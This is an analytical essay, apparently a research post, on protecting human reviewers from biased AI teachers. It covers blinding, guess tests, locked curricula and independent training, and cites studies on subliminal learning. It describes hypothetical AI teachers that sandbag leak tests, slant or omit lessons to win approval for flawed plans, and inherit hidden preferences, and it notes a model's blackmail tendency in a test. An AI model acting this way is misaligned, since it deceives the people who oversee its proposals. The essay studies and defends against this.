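Blinding a language model can be as simple as replacing the names in its prompt. *Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) tested this in drug discovery, where a model may favour famous genes whatever the data show. For each of four cancers, the study gave Anthropic's Claude a table of measurements on 100 genes and asked it to rank the 20 best drug targets from those measurements alone.

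In Cuccarese's protocol, the analyst first finds the columns containing names the model may have learned in training, then replaces each name with a code, such as Gene_088, that stays the same across all the data. The analyst checks for other features that could identify a gene and shuffles the rows. The model then ranks the coded genes in one fresh session and the named genes in another. Finally, the analyst turns the codes back into names.

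On average, hiding the names changed 16% of the top-20 list. Both versions included all 11 approved drug targets, so the differences were among the more speculative candidates. KRAS, a well-known cancer gene, ranked first in colorectal cancer under its own name and fifth under a code. When Claude could see the name, it cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which was not in the data. Names mattered more when the measurements separated the genes less clearly. Hiding them changed 10% of the list for acute myeloid leukaemia and 25% for glioblastoma, a brain cancer with less clear data. In a separate test on about 500 large American companies, hiding the stock-market symbols changed about 7 of the 20 recommended investments.

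Blinding lets an analyst see roughly how much of an answer came from the data. The measurement is rough because there was only one run per version for each cancer, so some of the 16% could be ordinary variation between runs. Cuccarese does not claim that the blinded lists are better. KRAS can be targeted with drugs, and a model that uses this fact may give better advice.

The codes may not have hidden KRAS, either. Cuccarese warns that a 42% mutation rate in colorectal cancer is enough to identify the gene, but the table still included that figure, and Claude cited it when ranking the coded gene. Claude may have recognised KRAS without saying so. The same could happen with a flood plan if the intermediary removed the river's name but left in its exact flow.

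### How the questions give the plan away

A reviewer's questions are harder to disguise than a column of names, because she asks about what worries her in the plan. Each question may reveal little by itself, but a capable model can work out from several of them which plan she is reviewing.

Li, Yu and Hirschberg (2026), in *Beyond Direct Identifiers*, study this problem for users who reveal personal details to a chatbot. They measure *k*-anonymity, where *k* is the number of people who match everything a text discloses. To estimate *k*, their program starts with the size of a population and multiplies it by the share of people who have each disclosed trait, given the traits already counted.

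The same calculation works for plans. Suppose a country has 400 flood schemes under review. A tenth of them would flood farmland, an eighth of those lie just below the meeting of two rivers, and a fifth of those protect a city with an old stone bridge. Then *k* = 400 × 1/10 × 1/8 × 1/5 = 1, so the teacher can identify the scheme from three ordinary questions. It needs far less information if it already knows that the real plan is one of four.

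Rewriting the questions helps only partly. In *Need to Know*, Huang, Cao and Yang (2026) trained a small model to rewrite users' questions, keeping the details needed for the answer and removing sensitive ones that were not. An AI judge found at least one kind of privacy leak in 68% of the rewrites, the lowest rate among the four systems compared. *PAPILLON* leaked in 76% of cases, and a standard tool that replaces names, dates and similar identifiers leaked in 86%. For both the trained rewriter and *PAPILLON*, the most common leak was a combination of clues that could identify someone.

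The rewriters also added a sensitive detail that the original question did not imply in 7.2% of all rewrites. One rewrite added a pet Chihuahua to a medical question about a child who suddenly turned pale. An intermediary that made mistakes like this could lead the teacher to address the wrong subject, so the reviewer should check that each rewritten request still covers what she wanted to know.

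Concepts that only an AI system has are especially hard to disguise. If the proposer's plan depends on an idea that none of the other plans use, any request for a lesson on that idea reveals to the teacher which plan is under review. Leaving the request out would keep the plan hidden, but the reviewer would then miss a concept she needs. Locking the lessons before anyone proposes a plan avoids this leak, because nobody has questions about the plan yet.

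### Testing the blind with guesses

The people running the review can test whether the requests reveal which plan is under review. They prepare 40 sets of requests, each time choosing the real plan at random from four candidates, and ask a model to identify it from each set. With no useful clues, the model should get 10 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(40 × ¼ × ¾), or about 2.7. A score of 22 would be 4.4 standard deviations above that average. Luck alone would produce a score that high about once in 20,000 tests, so the reviewers should conclude that the requests reveal the plan.

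A score near 10 is less conclusive. At the usual 5% significance level, the model needs at least 16 correct guesses to show a leak. A model that could identify the plan 40% of the time would score below 16 in about 44% of tests of this size. With 100 sets of requests, the test would detect the leak more than 90% of the time.

The teacher is a poor choice of guesser, because a teacher trying to influence the verdict has a reason to guess wrong on purpose. It is safer to give the log to another model that is at least as capable and has no stake in the verdict, and to reward that model for correct guesses. But this test measures only how well the plan can be inferred from the requests. A teacher built on the same base model as the proposer might predict the plan without any requests, by working out what it would have proposed itself.

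Quality staff at a crime laboratory in Houston slip invented cases, or decoys, in among the real ones to check the analysts' work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that analysts recognised 51 of the 901 decoys completed between September 2015 and the end of 2018. An analyst who correctly spots a decoy gets a Starbucks gift card, but a false alarm costs $1. The analyst must also explain what gave the decoy away. According to Forensic Resources, the laboratory's managers also act as a buffer between clients and analysts, withholding irrelevant facts such as a suspect's confession.

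The giveaways varied between sections of the laboratory. The drugs section accounted for 31 of the 51, because of small inconsistencies in how the decoys arrived and samples that didn't resemble real casework. Once, two analysts who worked near each other received the same sample and noticed that their readings were almost identical. In other sections, a batch of blood kits had consecutive case numbers, and a firearms examiner recognised a gun from the laboratory's own collection. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began writing more messily, sometimes with the wrong hand. Decoy requests sent to a teacher could be recognised in similar ways, for instance if they shared phrasing or were tidier than those of a real reviewer, who repeats herself, misuses terms and goes back to points she didn't follow.

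The 51 recognised cases don't show how well the analysts could tell decoys from real cases, because nobody asked them to guess about every case. Some correct guesses were lucky. One firearms examiner correctly identified a decoy because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. A guess test accounts for luck by comparing the score with chance.

### What the reviewer loses

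If the guess test finds a leak, the intermediary can make its requests more general, but general lessons are less useful for judging a particular plan. Huang and colleagues' results on medical exam questions give some idea of how much usefulness could be lost. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 79.5% correctly with the original questions and 64.2% after the standard tool had replaced the identifiers. Huang and colleagues' own rewriter kept 71% of the medical details needed for the answer when trained with the full reward, but only 30% when trained without any reward for keeping useful details.

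Their rule for what to pass on also suits teaching. A detail should go to the stronger model only if the task requires it. A lesson on flood timing may need the delay between the peaks on two tributaries, but it doesn't need the tributaries' names.

Blinding also makes conversation harder. Kim and colleagues want a teacher to build up a picture of what its pupil knows, which it can't do if it starts afresh with each request. If the reviewer's third question shows that she has confused the height of a flood with its volume, the teacher won't have that information when it answers her fourth. The intermediary could add a short note about the misunderstanding, but the note may also hint at which plan is under review. Losing the earlier conversation probably matters little for a concept that takes one lesson to explain, but for a long chain of unfamiliar ideas it could be worse than a slight bias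 in the teaching.

### Commissioning several courses and keeping one

Someone who wants the plan approved can get round blinding by ordering several courses and showing the reviewer only the one most favourable to the plan. This works even if every teacher is unbiased, and the reviewer would still hear, truthfully, that a blinded teacher had written her lessons. A teacher that draws four of the twelve flood lessons at random will include at least three favourable ones 27% of the time. The chance of getting at least one such course is 80% with five courses (1 − 0.727⁵) and 96% with ten.

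Lawyers can do the same with experts. Gelbach's *Expert Mining and Required Disclosure* (2014) compares this to repeating a soil test until it gives the desired result. If the test wrongly reports contamination in 5% of clean samples, 25 tests of clean soil will produce at least one false alarm 72% of the time.

Robertson's original proposal dealt with this by requiring a litigant who uses a blinded opinion in court to disclose every other blinded opinion obtained on the same question. A litigant may still withhold an unfavourable blinded opinion and hire an ordinary expert instead. Gelbach agrees that the disclosure rule would discourage shopping around but argues that it would not always stop it. Suppose the soil test also misses 20% of contaminated samples, and the jury starts at even odds. One positive and one negative result would have a probability of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 if the soil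 is clean and 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 if it is contaminated. The probability that the soil is clean then falls to 0.0475 / 0.2075, or 23%. A plaintiff whose first test came back negative could therefore gain from a second, even after disclosing both.

Gelbach suggests that courts could exclude every expert after the first, but points out that extra opinions may make verdicts more accurate if the jury knows about all of them. Robertson, in *The Problem of Biased Experts, and Blinding as a Solution*, replies that experts, unlike soil tests, rarely have known error rates. A litigant with an unfavourable blinded opinion would usually do better to hide it and hire an ordinary expert.

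Robertson also pointed out that experts and lawyers each charge hundreds of dollars an hour, which makes repeated attempts expensive. Another course from an AI teacher costs very little, so a plan review needs stricter rules than Robertson's. The intermediary should work for the reviewer and order all the courses itself, so that the proposer's developer can't discard a blinded course and substitute an ordinary one. If it orders several, it can show the reviewer all of them or choose one at random. A random choice brings the chance of at least three favourable lessons back down to 27%, however many courses there are.

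### Preferences for a whole class of plans

Hiding the real plan from the tutor, even perfectly, protects only against bias from a stake in a particular plan. A tutor that consistently favours higher walls can slant every lesson towards them without knowing which plan is real. Similarly, if a tutor favours giving AI systems control of more infrastructure and all four candidate plans include automated floodgates, it can help whichever plan is real by playing down the risk of software failure in every lesson.

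The guess test wouldn't find this slant, because the tutor isn't guessing. More decoys wouldn't remove it either, but decoys without automated gates would let a tester check whether the tutor describes the gates more favorably than the alternatives. Until someone makes that comparison, the reviewer has no reason to trust lessons about the gates more because a blinded tutor wrote them, though the mock jurors' response to blinded experts suggests that she probably would trust them more.

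## Fixing the curriculum before any plan is proposed

If the teacher writes its lessons before the proposer starts work, a reviewer's questions can't reveal the plan to it. The teacher may still be biased toward the proposer's developer, but it has to choose its lessons without knowing what the proposer will recommend.

### Writing and locking the lessons

The organisers of the review start with a class of decisions, such as choosing flood schemes for river cities. They ask the teaching AI to list every concept that might bear on those decisions and to note which kinds of plan each tends to count for or against. Outside experts add what they think is missing. The organisers then choose the concepts that a reviewer has time to learn, and the teaching AI writes a lesson on each. No company that expects to submit a plan takes part.

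The organisers should also keep a list of the concepts they left out. The flood-plan reviewer couldn't correct for missing lessons because she didn't know what they were. A one-line description of each would let her make some allowance for them. She should get the list only after the proposer has submitted its plan, because a proposer that saw it earlier would know what she hadn't been taught.

The organisers can make any later change to the lessons detectable by using a hash function, a program that turns any file into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in a lesson changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that produces the same string. The organisers publish the string and the date in a public register but keep the lessons private. After the review, they release the lessons so that anyone can recompute the string and check that it matches.

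Someone could still lock twenty different curricula in advance and later reveal only the one that suits the plan. To prevent this, the organisers should make a single numbered entry in the register for each review before they invite any plans.

Until the proposer submits its plan, only the writers and the outside experts should see the lessons. This may be hard to enforce, because a lesson on a public website can end up in the proposer's training data, and a teacher that serves many customers might explain the same concepts in the same way to someone at the proposer's company. Reviewers who take the course early may also talk about it.

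### Why the order of moves matters

Suppose twelve concepts are relevant to a class of plans and the curriculum covers eight of them. Each plan the proposer could submit has one flaw, which only one of the twelve concepts reveals. The reviewer notices the flaw if she has learned that concept and misses it otherwise.

A proposer that can't see the curriculum has to guess which flaw the reviewer will miss, and the reviewer catches it 8 times in 12. A proposer that reads the curriculum first picks one of the four flaws that no lesson covers, and the reviewer never catches it. Letting the teacher see the plan before writing the curriculum is no better if the teacher is trying to get the plan approved, because it can leave out the one concept that would expose the flaw.

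Secrecy is a fragile defence, because a capable proposer could probably predict much of what a sensible expert would teach. It is safer to write lessons on all twelve concepts, have the proposer seal its plan, and only then draw eight lessons at random. The proposer can seal the plan by publishing its hash, as the organisers do to lock the lessons. Every flaw then has the same two-in-three chance of being found, even if the proposer has read all twelve lessons.

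| Order of moves | Chance that the reviewer catches the flaw |
|---|---|
| Organisers lock eight lessons in secret, then the proposer chooses a plan | 67% |
| Proposer reads the eight lessons, then chooses a plan | 0% |
| A teacher that wants approval sees the plan, then chooses eight lessons | 0% |
| Proposer seals its plan, then the organisers draw eight of twelve lessons | 67% |
| Proposer seals its plan, then the organisers add three random lessons to five compulsory ones | 43% |

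If the proposer knows how the eight lessons are chosen from the twelve concepts, no method can guarantee more than a two in three chance that the course covers the proposer's flaw. Every course includes eight concepts, so the twelve concepts' chances of appearing add up to eight. At least one concept must therefore have a chance of two thirds or lower, and the proposer can choose the matching flaw. Compulsory lessons lower this limit. With five, it falls to about 43%, because the proposer can pick a flaw from the other seven concepts, which share the three remaining places. The organisers might still accept that if the five compulsory lessons cover the most dangerous flaws.

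A random draw also lets the organisers publish all the lessons years ahead, so critics can find mistakes in them. But the draw only helps when the reviewer is short of time. If the writers have never thought of four of the concepts, no draw will include them.

Even two in three is optimistic, because it assumes every lesson works. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts solved fewer than half of the new puzzles afterwards. If a reviewer spotted a flaw half the time after the relevant lesson, she would catch one flawed plan in three.

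Repeated submissions weaken the procedure further. If the organisers draw new lessons for each submission, a proposer that can submit five flawed plans has an 87% chance of getting at least one past the reviewer (1 − (2/3)⁵). If they keep the same secret curriculum, a proposer that tries a different flaw each time has a 93% chance, and it can use any gap it finds in every later plan. So the organisers should limit resubmissions as well as draw new lessons.

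### Adding a lesson after the plan arrives

A plan may depend on a concept that the curriculum lacks, and the reviewer can't judge the plan properly without it. But adding a lesson after the plan arrives brings back the problem that the early lock solved. If the flood-plan reviewer had finished a balanced course at even odds and the proposer could then request two extra lessons that favoured its plan, she would end up at 80%.

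An amendment procedure can limit this. The reviewer identifies the step in the plan that she can't follow, and the proposer has no say in what she asks for. She records a provisional verdict before receiving any more teaching. The intermediary then passes her question to the teacher as it would in a blinded review. The teacher writes one lesson that explains the concept and another on the conditions in which it fails or misleads. The organisers enter both lessons in the register with the reason for the amendment. The reviewer studies the two lessons together, then gives a second verdict.

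The paired lesson doesn't have to cancel out the first, because some concepts do show that a plan is good. A reviewer who always heard an equally strong case on each side could never learn that.

If her two verdicts differ, anyone reading the record can see that the decision depended on a late lesson. The organisers could then have another panel learn the concept from a different teacher and judge the plan. They should also add the new lessons to the curriculum for later plans, so that the next proposer to use the concept does not need an amendment.

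These rules suit recurring decisions, where experts know most of the relevant concepts in advance. If a plan rests on ideas only the proposer has, nearly all the teaching would happen through amendments, so fixing the curriculum early would protect very little.

### A general economics course for judges

The strongest evidence on how a general course affects later verdicts comes from American judges. From 1976 to 1998, the Manne Economics Institute for Federal Judges ran intensive two-week economics courses on topics including prices, property rights, contracts, monopoly, regulation and basic statistics. The courses were not about any pending case. Pro-business foundations and corporations provided much of the money. The organiser, Henry Manne, recalled writing to eleven major corporations with an appeal that stressed antitrust law, and all eleven gave $10,000. By 1990, 40% of federal judges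 had attended.

In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) estimated how the course changed judges' decisions by comparing judges on the same court who attended in different years. Judges who never attended were a poor comparison group because they already differed from attendees before the course, and the two groups' decisions were changing at different rates. The organisers admitted judges in order of application, and from 1977 into the late 1980s there were more applicants than places, so the year a judge attended depended partly on luck.

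In simplified form, the researchers estimated

*Y* = *a* + *c* + *γZ* + error,

where *Y* is a judge's decision in a case, *a* is that judge's usual tendency, *c* is whatever affected the whole court that year, and *Z* is 0 before the course and 1 after it. The effect of the course is *γ*. Suppose a judge who attended in 1980 went from voting against regulators 40% of the time to 60%, while a colleague who attended in 1984 went from 40% to 44% over the same period. The estimate of *γ* would be 16 percentage points. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so the two judges should have had similar cases.

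The data covered about 200,000 appeal cases and a million criminal sentences.

| Decision | Estimated change after the course |
|---|---|
| Voting against labour and environmental regulators | Up 16 to 17 percentage points |
| Sending a convicted defendant to prison, all crimes | Up 6 points |
| Sending a convicted defendant to prison, non-drug crimes | Up 8 points |
| Sending a convicted defendant to prison, drug crimes | Up 4 points, not statistically significant |
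| Length of sentence | Up 19.6% |

The change in sentencing is surprising because the course did not emphasise criminal law. Economic theory didn't clearly predict the direction either, because harsher penalties may deter crime, but prisons are expensive and prisoners don't work. The judges seem to have applied a way of thinking from lessons on markets to sentencing. Organisers who checked a curriculum only for lessons on a plan's subject would miss an effect like this.

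Although the list of lecturers looked balanced, George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that Manne kept the liberal economists to unfamiliar topics. Priest remarked, "A liberal economist teaching supply and demand is hardly dangerous." The lecturers included Milton Friedman, the best-known free-market economist of the time, and Paul Samuelson, a prominent liberal. Samuelson usually talked about personal investment, and Orley Ashenfelter, who taught some of the statistics, used the weather to predict wine prices and followed this with a tasting. Friedman always began with the case for legalising recreational drugs, which may be why the course had less effect on drug sentences.

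The evidence has several weaknesses. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, votes on regulators were already changing in the three years before the course, so some judges may have signed up because their views were shifting. This earlier change disappears in several variants of the analysis while the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues can't rule out that explanation. The effect on these votes disappears when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of each judge's year on the bench. Because the comparison group eventually took the course too, the method can't measure long-run effects.

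The lessons may not have caused the whole change. The organisers paid for a beachside hotel, invited the judges' families, and afterwards sent the judges reading material and invitations to other events. Republican-appointed judges who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network. The result on antitrust, the subject of Manne's appeal to donors, is also weaker than it once looked. In the working-paper version, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2022) reported that trained judges favoured laxer enforcement. In the later version, with only about 100 cases to compare, they describe the results as mixed.

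### Corrected errors or tilted verdicts

A change in verdicts after a course doesn't show that the course was biased, because judges who had ignored the costs of regulation might have been making mistakes that the economists corrected. In 1993, a judge who had attended rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to build a new water supply after groundwater contamination and charge local producers for it. He objected to the agency's "unrestrained spending discretion". His objection could be a sensible check on waste or a sign that he had learned to give too little weight to clean water.

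Ash and colleagues cite some evidence for correction. Michael Baye and Joshua Wright found in 2011 that litigants were less likely to appeal antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. The course also taught nothing outside mainstream economics. However, later judges did not cite trained judges' opinions more often, and the trained judges used no more statistical language than before. None of these measures shows whether a particular vote was right.

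The direction of the change doesn't show which reading is right either, because errors can mostly favor one side, and correcting them would then move verdicts toward the other. To separate the two readings, researchers would need cases where they could establish the right outcome without relying on the economics taught in the course, and votes on regulators rarely provide such cases.

Economics has also changed since then. Much of the course relied on the simple price theory of the 1970s, and later research suggests that swift and certain punishment may deter crime more than severe punishment does. Some of the extra prison sentences may therefore have been based on a theory that was respectable when the judges learned it but incomplete. A locked curriculum can become outdated in the same way, so each lesson needs an expiry date as well as a starting date.

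Whichever reading is right, a course can change a whole class of verdicts without being about any one case. Ash and colleagues' lowest estimate of the increase in conservative votes in economic cases is 5 percentage points among judges who attended. If 40% of appeal judges attended, that is roughly 2 points across the courts, or a tenth of the 20-point rise in conservative voting between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s.

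### The climate chapter in the judges' reference manual

A current dispute concerns the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, which teaches US federal judges how to handle cases that involve science. According to the National Academies' *Science for Judges* project page, a committee of the Academies developed the fourth edition with the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' education agency. They published it on December 31, 2025, and it was the first edition to include a chapter on climate science. The chapter addressed no particular case, but nearly two dozen climate lawsuits were already seeking to hold fossil-fuel companies liable for what could be billions of dollars, so it was clear which verdicts the chapter might affect.

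On January 29, 2026, 27 state attorneys general demanded that the Center withdraw the chapter. They objected that it offered "conclusive opinions on matters of serious dispute" and that its authors had consulted nobody who doubted the scientific consensus. On February 6 the Center replied that it had removed the chapter and gave no further explanation. Republican critics also accused the chapter's authors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton of Columbia University, of favouring climate lawsuits.

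In *Authors’ Defense of the “Reference Guide on Climate Science”*, Wentz and Horton (2026) reply that the human cause of climate change is the only climate finding they present as settled. They say that their chapter describes varying degrees of uncertainty about particular impacts and takes no position on whether climate change caused the kinds of injury at issue in lawsuits. The chapter also covers criticisms of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body whose findings it cites most. The critics wanted it to include a 2025 report by five researchers the Trump administration had chosen. Wentz and Horton answer that this report was not peer reviewed and that other scientists found it full of selective evidence. Scientists and judges reviewed their own chapter, according to a statement by the two quoted in Mogensen’s *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from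 judges’ manual*.

The National Academy of Sciences at first kept the chapter on its website. Clark (2026) reported in *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* that President Trump ordered officials in July to look at the Academies' federal funding. The Academy took the chapter down on August 7. Its statement *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) announces an independent review of how the Academy produced the chapter and whether its procedures ensured objectivity, but the review will not examine the validity of climate science.

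On August 28, Comer (2026), the chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to the Academy that he feared a "performative whitewashing". In October, Pielke (2026) reported in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies* that more than 40% of the text in the sections on extreme weather came from a 2020 law review article, copied or lightly reworded. The article's lead author, Michael Burger, is a lawyer with the firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing fossil-fuel companies. Pielke calls this ghost authorship. Wentz and Horton were Burger's co-authors on that article, so they may simply have reused their own work. Even so, a judge would probably want to know that someone with a stake in the lawsuits had helped to write the text.

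A spokesperson for the Academies had told Clark that the review should finish by the fall. On October 15, ten weeks after the chapter came down, the National Academy of Sciences announced that the review had started.

People who want the chapter removed also have interests at stake. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes a campaign by oil-industry allies against attribution science, which estimates how much climate change worsened a particular disaster. If the campaign succeeds, it could save fossil-fuel companies billions. Removing a lesson on that subject while the lawsuits are pending could influence verdicts as much as adding one, so the rules for amending a curriculum should cover deletions. Anyone who asks for a deletion should disclose their interests, and the organisers should publish their own reasons and tell reviewers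 which lesson is missing.

The names on a curriculum don't reliably show how carefully anyone checked it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the manual's foreword but, as Clark notes, testified that she had not read its climate chapter. The register should therefore record who read each lesson as well as who wrote it.

### Teachers that favour a whole class of plans

Like blinding, fixing the lessons before any plan is proposed prevents the teaching AI from tailoring them to one plan, but it doesn't prevent the AI from slanting them toward all plans of a certain kind.

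The lock may even make this teacher more persuasive. Ash and colleagues draw on a 2011 model by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow to explain why the economics course had so much influence. In that model, a biased party chooses in advance how to investigate a question and must report whatever it finds. A locked curriculum is a similar commitment, since the teacher can't withdraw a lesson that turns out to count against a plan it favors.

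Suppose 30 of every 100 plans in some class are sound, and the reviewer approves any plan with at least a 50% chance of being sound. Without lessons, she would reject all 100. With a complete course, she would recognise every flawed plan and approve only the 30 sound ones. A teacher that maximises approvals would instead teach her to recognise 40 of the 70 flawed plans and omit the concepts she needs to recognise the other 30. She would then approve the remaining 60 plans, because half of them are sound and she can't tell which.

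Even if the reviewer knew exactly what the teacher had done, she might have no reason to decide differently. Yet she would make 30 mistakes per 100 plans, as many as if she had taken no lessons and rejected every plan. In the cheap-talk model, she would ignore a teacher that wanted plans approved regardless of their merits, but she can't sensibly ignore this course because it exposes 40 bad plans.

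A random draw wouldn't help, because the missing concepts were never among the lessons. Someone who would lose from bad approvals has to notice the gap and add lessons before the lock. For flood schemes, towns downstream could hire hydrologists to do this. For concepts that only AI systems understand, another AI system would have to provide the extra lessons, and it would be little help if it shared the first one's preferences.

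## Training the tutor independently of the proposer

Even with blinding or a locked curriculum, a tutor may be able to slant its lessons towards a whole class of plans. This does most harm when the proposer has the same preference. If both systems favour automated floodgates, the proposer will recommend them and the tutor's lessons will make them look safe, even if neither system has any information about the other. Independent training makes a shared preference less likely by giving the tutor a different lineage (base model, training data and teacher models) from the proposer's.

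A base model is a network that has completed the first and longest phase of training, in which it learns to predict enormous amounts of text. The developer then fine-tunes it, or trains it further on a smaller set of examples, to turn it into an assistant, a tutor or a planner.

### Degrees of independence

| The tutor is | What this removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A new session of the proposer | Memory of writing the plan | Every preference and blind spot, and the ability to guess what it would have proposed |
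| A different fine-tune of the same base model | Habits from the proposer's own fine-tuning | The base model's errors, the developer's interest, and an easy route for hidden traits |
| A different base model from the same developer | The shared starting point | The developer's interest, and often the same data, graders and teacher models |
| A model from a different developer | The developer's interest, and usually the shared base | Shared web data, and any training on the proposer's outputs |
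| A model from a different developer, with different data and methods | Most inherited preferences | Errors in the human knowledge that both learned from |

The order is rough, because one company can build on another's base model. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied one such family. DeepSeek trained mathematical models from Alibaba's Qwen series on answers from its own R1 model, and other groups then trained the results further. A tutor from one of those groups would come from a third developer but have an Alibaba base and a DeepSeek teacher.

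### How a preference passes through unrelated data

If a developer builds the tutor and the proposer on the same base model, removing the proposer's opinions from the tutor's training data may not keep the two independent. The tutor could still acquire those opinions through subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, where a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from data unrelated to the trait.

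Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment. They told a copy of Qwen that it loved a particular animal, actor or politician, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded badly formatted answers and kept 10,000. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Qwen on those numbers, without the instruction, and asked it to name its favourites. For comparison, they fine-tuned a control copy on numbers from a Qwen that had not been given the instruction.

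The copy trained on number sequences from a teacher biased toward Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for the control copy. Reading the sequences would not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier trained to tell a biased teacher's sequences from ordinary ones scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In simplified form, suppose the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small change Δ, which carries the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes a small training step of size *η* to close that gap, its weights move by *ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ. To see whether this is towards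 the teacher, multiply the movement by Δ:

Δ · (*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*|*J*Δ|².

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. A student with different starting weights has a different *J*, so the argument no longer connects its movement to Δ.

### The claim that the effect is an artefact

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect comes from one fine-tuning method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets how many directions the addition can use. They found that preferences transferred most strongly at intermediate ranks and did not transfer when the researchers trained all the weights.

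Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) answer in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that this comparison used one learning rate for every rank, which was too low for the smallest ranks. Once they tuned the rate for each rank, the preference transferred best at the smallest ranks. With 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. Full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly with 500,000 examples, so the effect is not specific to LoRA, but LoRA needs far less data to produce it. This is a concern for tutors because LoRA is a common, cheap way to specialise a model.

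Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50% of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in 13% without one. Feng and colleagues tested their students with the training prompt, so their results don't contradict this. A tester should therefore try a tutor with several system prompts, including the one it will have in the review.

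The effect also varies between models. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that it was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Choosing a tutor for this apparent immunity would be risky, because Hu, Koyejo and Potts produced the effect in models that had seemed immune by changing how they trained them, for instance by adjusting only the part that represents individual words (*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, 2026).

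### Traits more complex than a favourite animal

A favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a slant in a course on floods. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested more complex traits, again with the same base model for teacher and student. One teacher had learned to count letters accurately. A student trained on its answers to unrelated questions improved from 27% to 60% on letter counting. Another teacher had learned to reply in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on its number sequences replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none with men's names.

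The second result suggests that a tutor could inherit a slant that appears only under certain conditions, such as in lessons about automated gates, so a tester who never asked about gates would miss it.

Testing the tutor only for the proposer's exact preference can also miss a related preference that the tutor has inherited. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) gave teacher models one of 30 preferences at a time and measured how the student's liking for all 30 changed. In 75% of cases, some other preference grew more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could increase its student's preference for green more than for emerald. If a proposer favours automated floodgates, testers should also check whether the tutor favours automation in general.

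### How much a different base model helps

Several experiments suggest that number sequences transfer little or no preference between different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for three animals in both directions between Qwen and OLMo, an openly documented model family, and found no transfer. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked for weaker effects in thousands of training runs on small models. They counted the students whose preference was stronger than every control student's, and measured how far each had risen above its own control.

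| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

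A different starting point greatly reduced the typical effect, but a few students still changed a lot. The largest rises may overstate the risk in practice, because the strongest results between different Pythia models often came after training long enough to harm the students' general language ability.

The protection was much weaker when students learned from the teacher's next-word probabilities instead of from finished text. In that case, Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for pairs that shared a model. Much of the signal came from the probabilities of animal words. When the researchers left those out, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

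A tutor is more likely to be trained on another model's ordinary answers than on its number sequences, and ordinary answers can pass on more of that model's traits. Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, trained a base model from Meta's Llama family on a Qwen model's answers to about 20,000 general questions. The Qwen model often denies documented facts about subjects that are politically sensitive in China. A filter found only four answers on such subjects, and Conmy removed them. The trained Llama still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a separate test, compared with about 1% before training and about 44% for Qwen.

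Conmy suggests that the student may have learned the habit from clues that the filter missed in answers on politics in general. If so, this isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense. Habits also don't transfer every time. When Conmy tried to pass on Gemma's tendency to blackmail someone in a contrived test, one student from another family hardly changed, while a second went from about 5% to 26%. But for someone choosing a tutor, the result with Llama shows that neither a different base model nor a filter for the sensitive subject is enough to rule out transfer.

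### Why a different company may share a lineage

Developers train their models on many of the same public web pages, some of which other models wrote. As Feng and colleagues note, models also write training examples on request, filter web text, label which of two answers is better and grade other models' work. Any of these jobs can link two model lineages.

A model can pass on a bias through data it selects but did not write. Researchers using logit-linear selection start with existing pairs of answers, one marked as better. They measure how much an instruction such as "You really love owls" shifts a model towards the better answer in each pair, and keep the pairs with the largest shifts. Student models trained on those pairs come to favour owls. Hu and colleagues report that this method also transfers biases to students with different base models.

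Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, is a more direct link and can also connect models from the same developer. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces two odd behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, one of them confusion about the date, largely to the model that supplied its fine-tuning answers.

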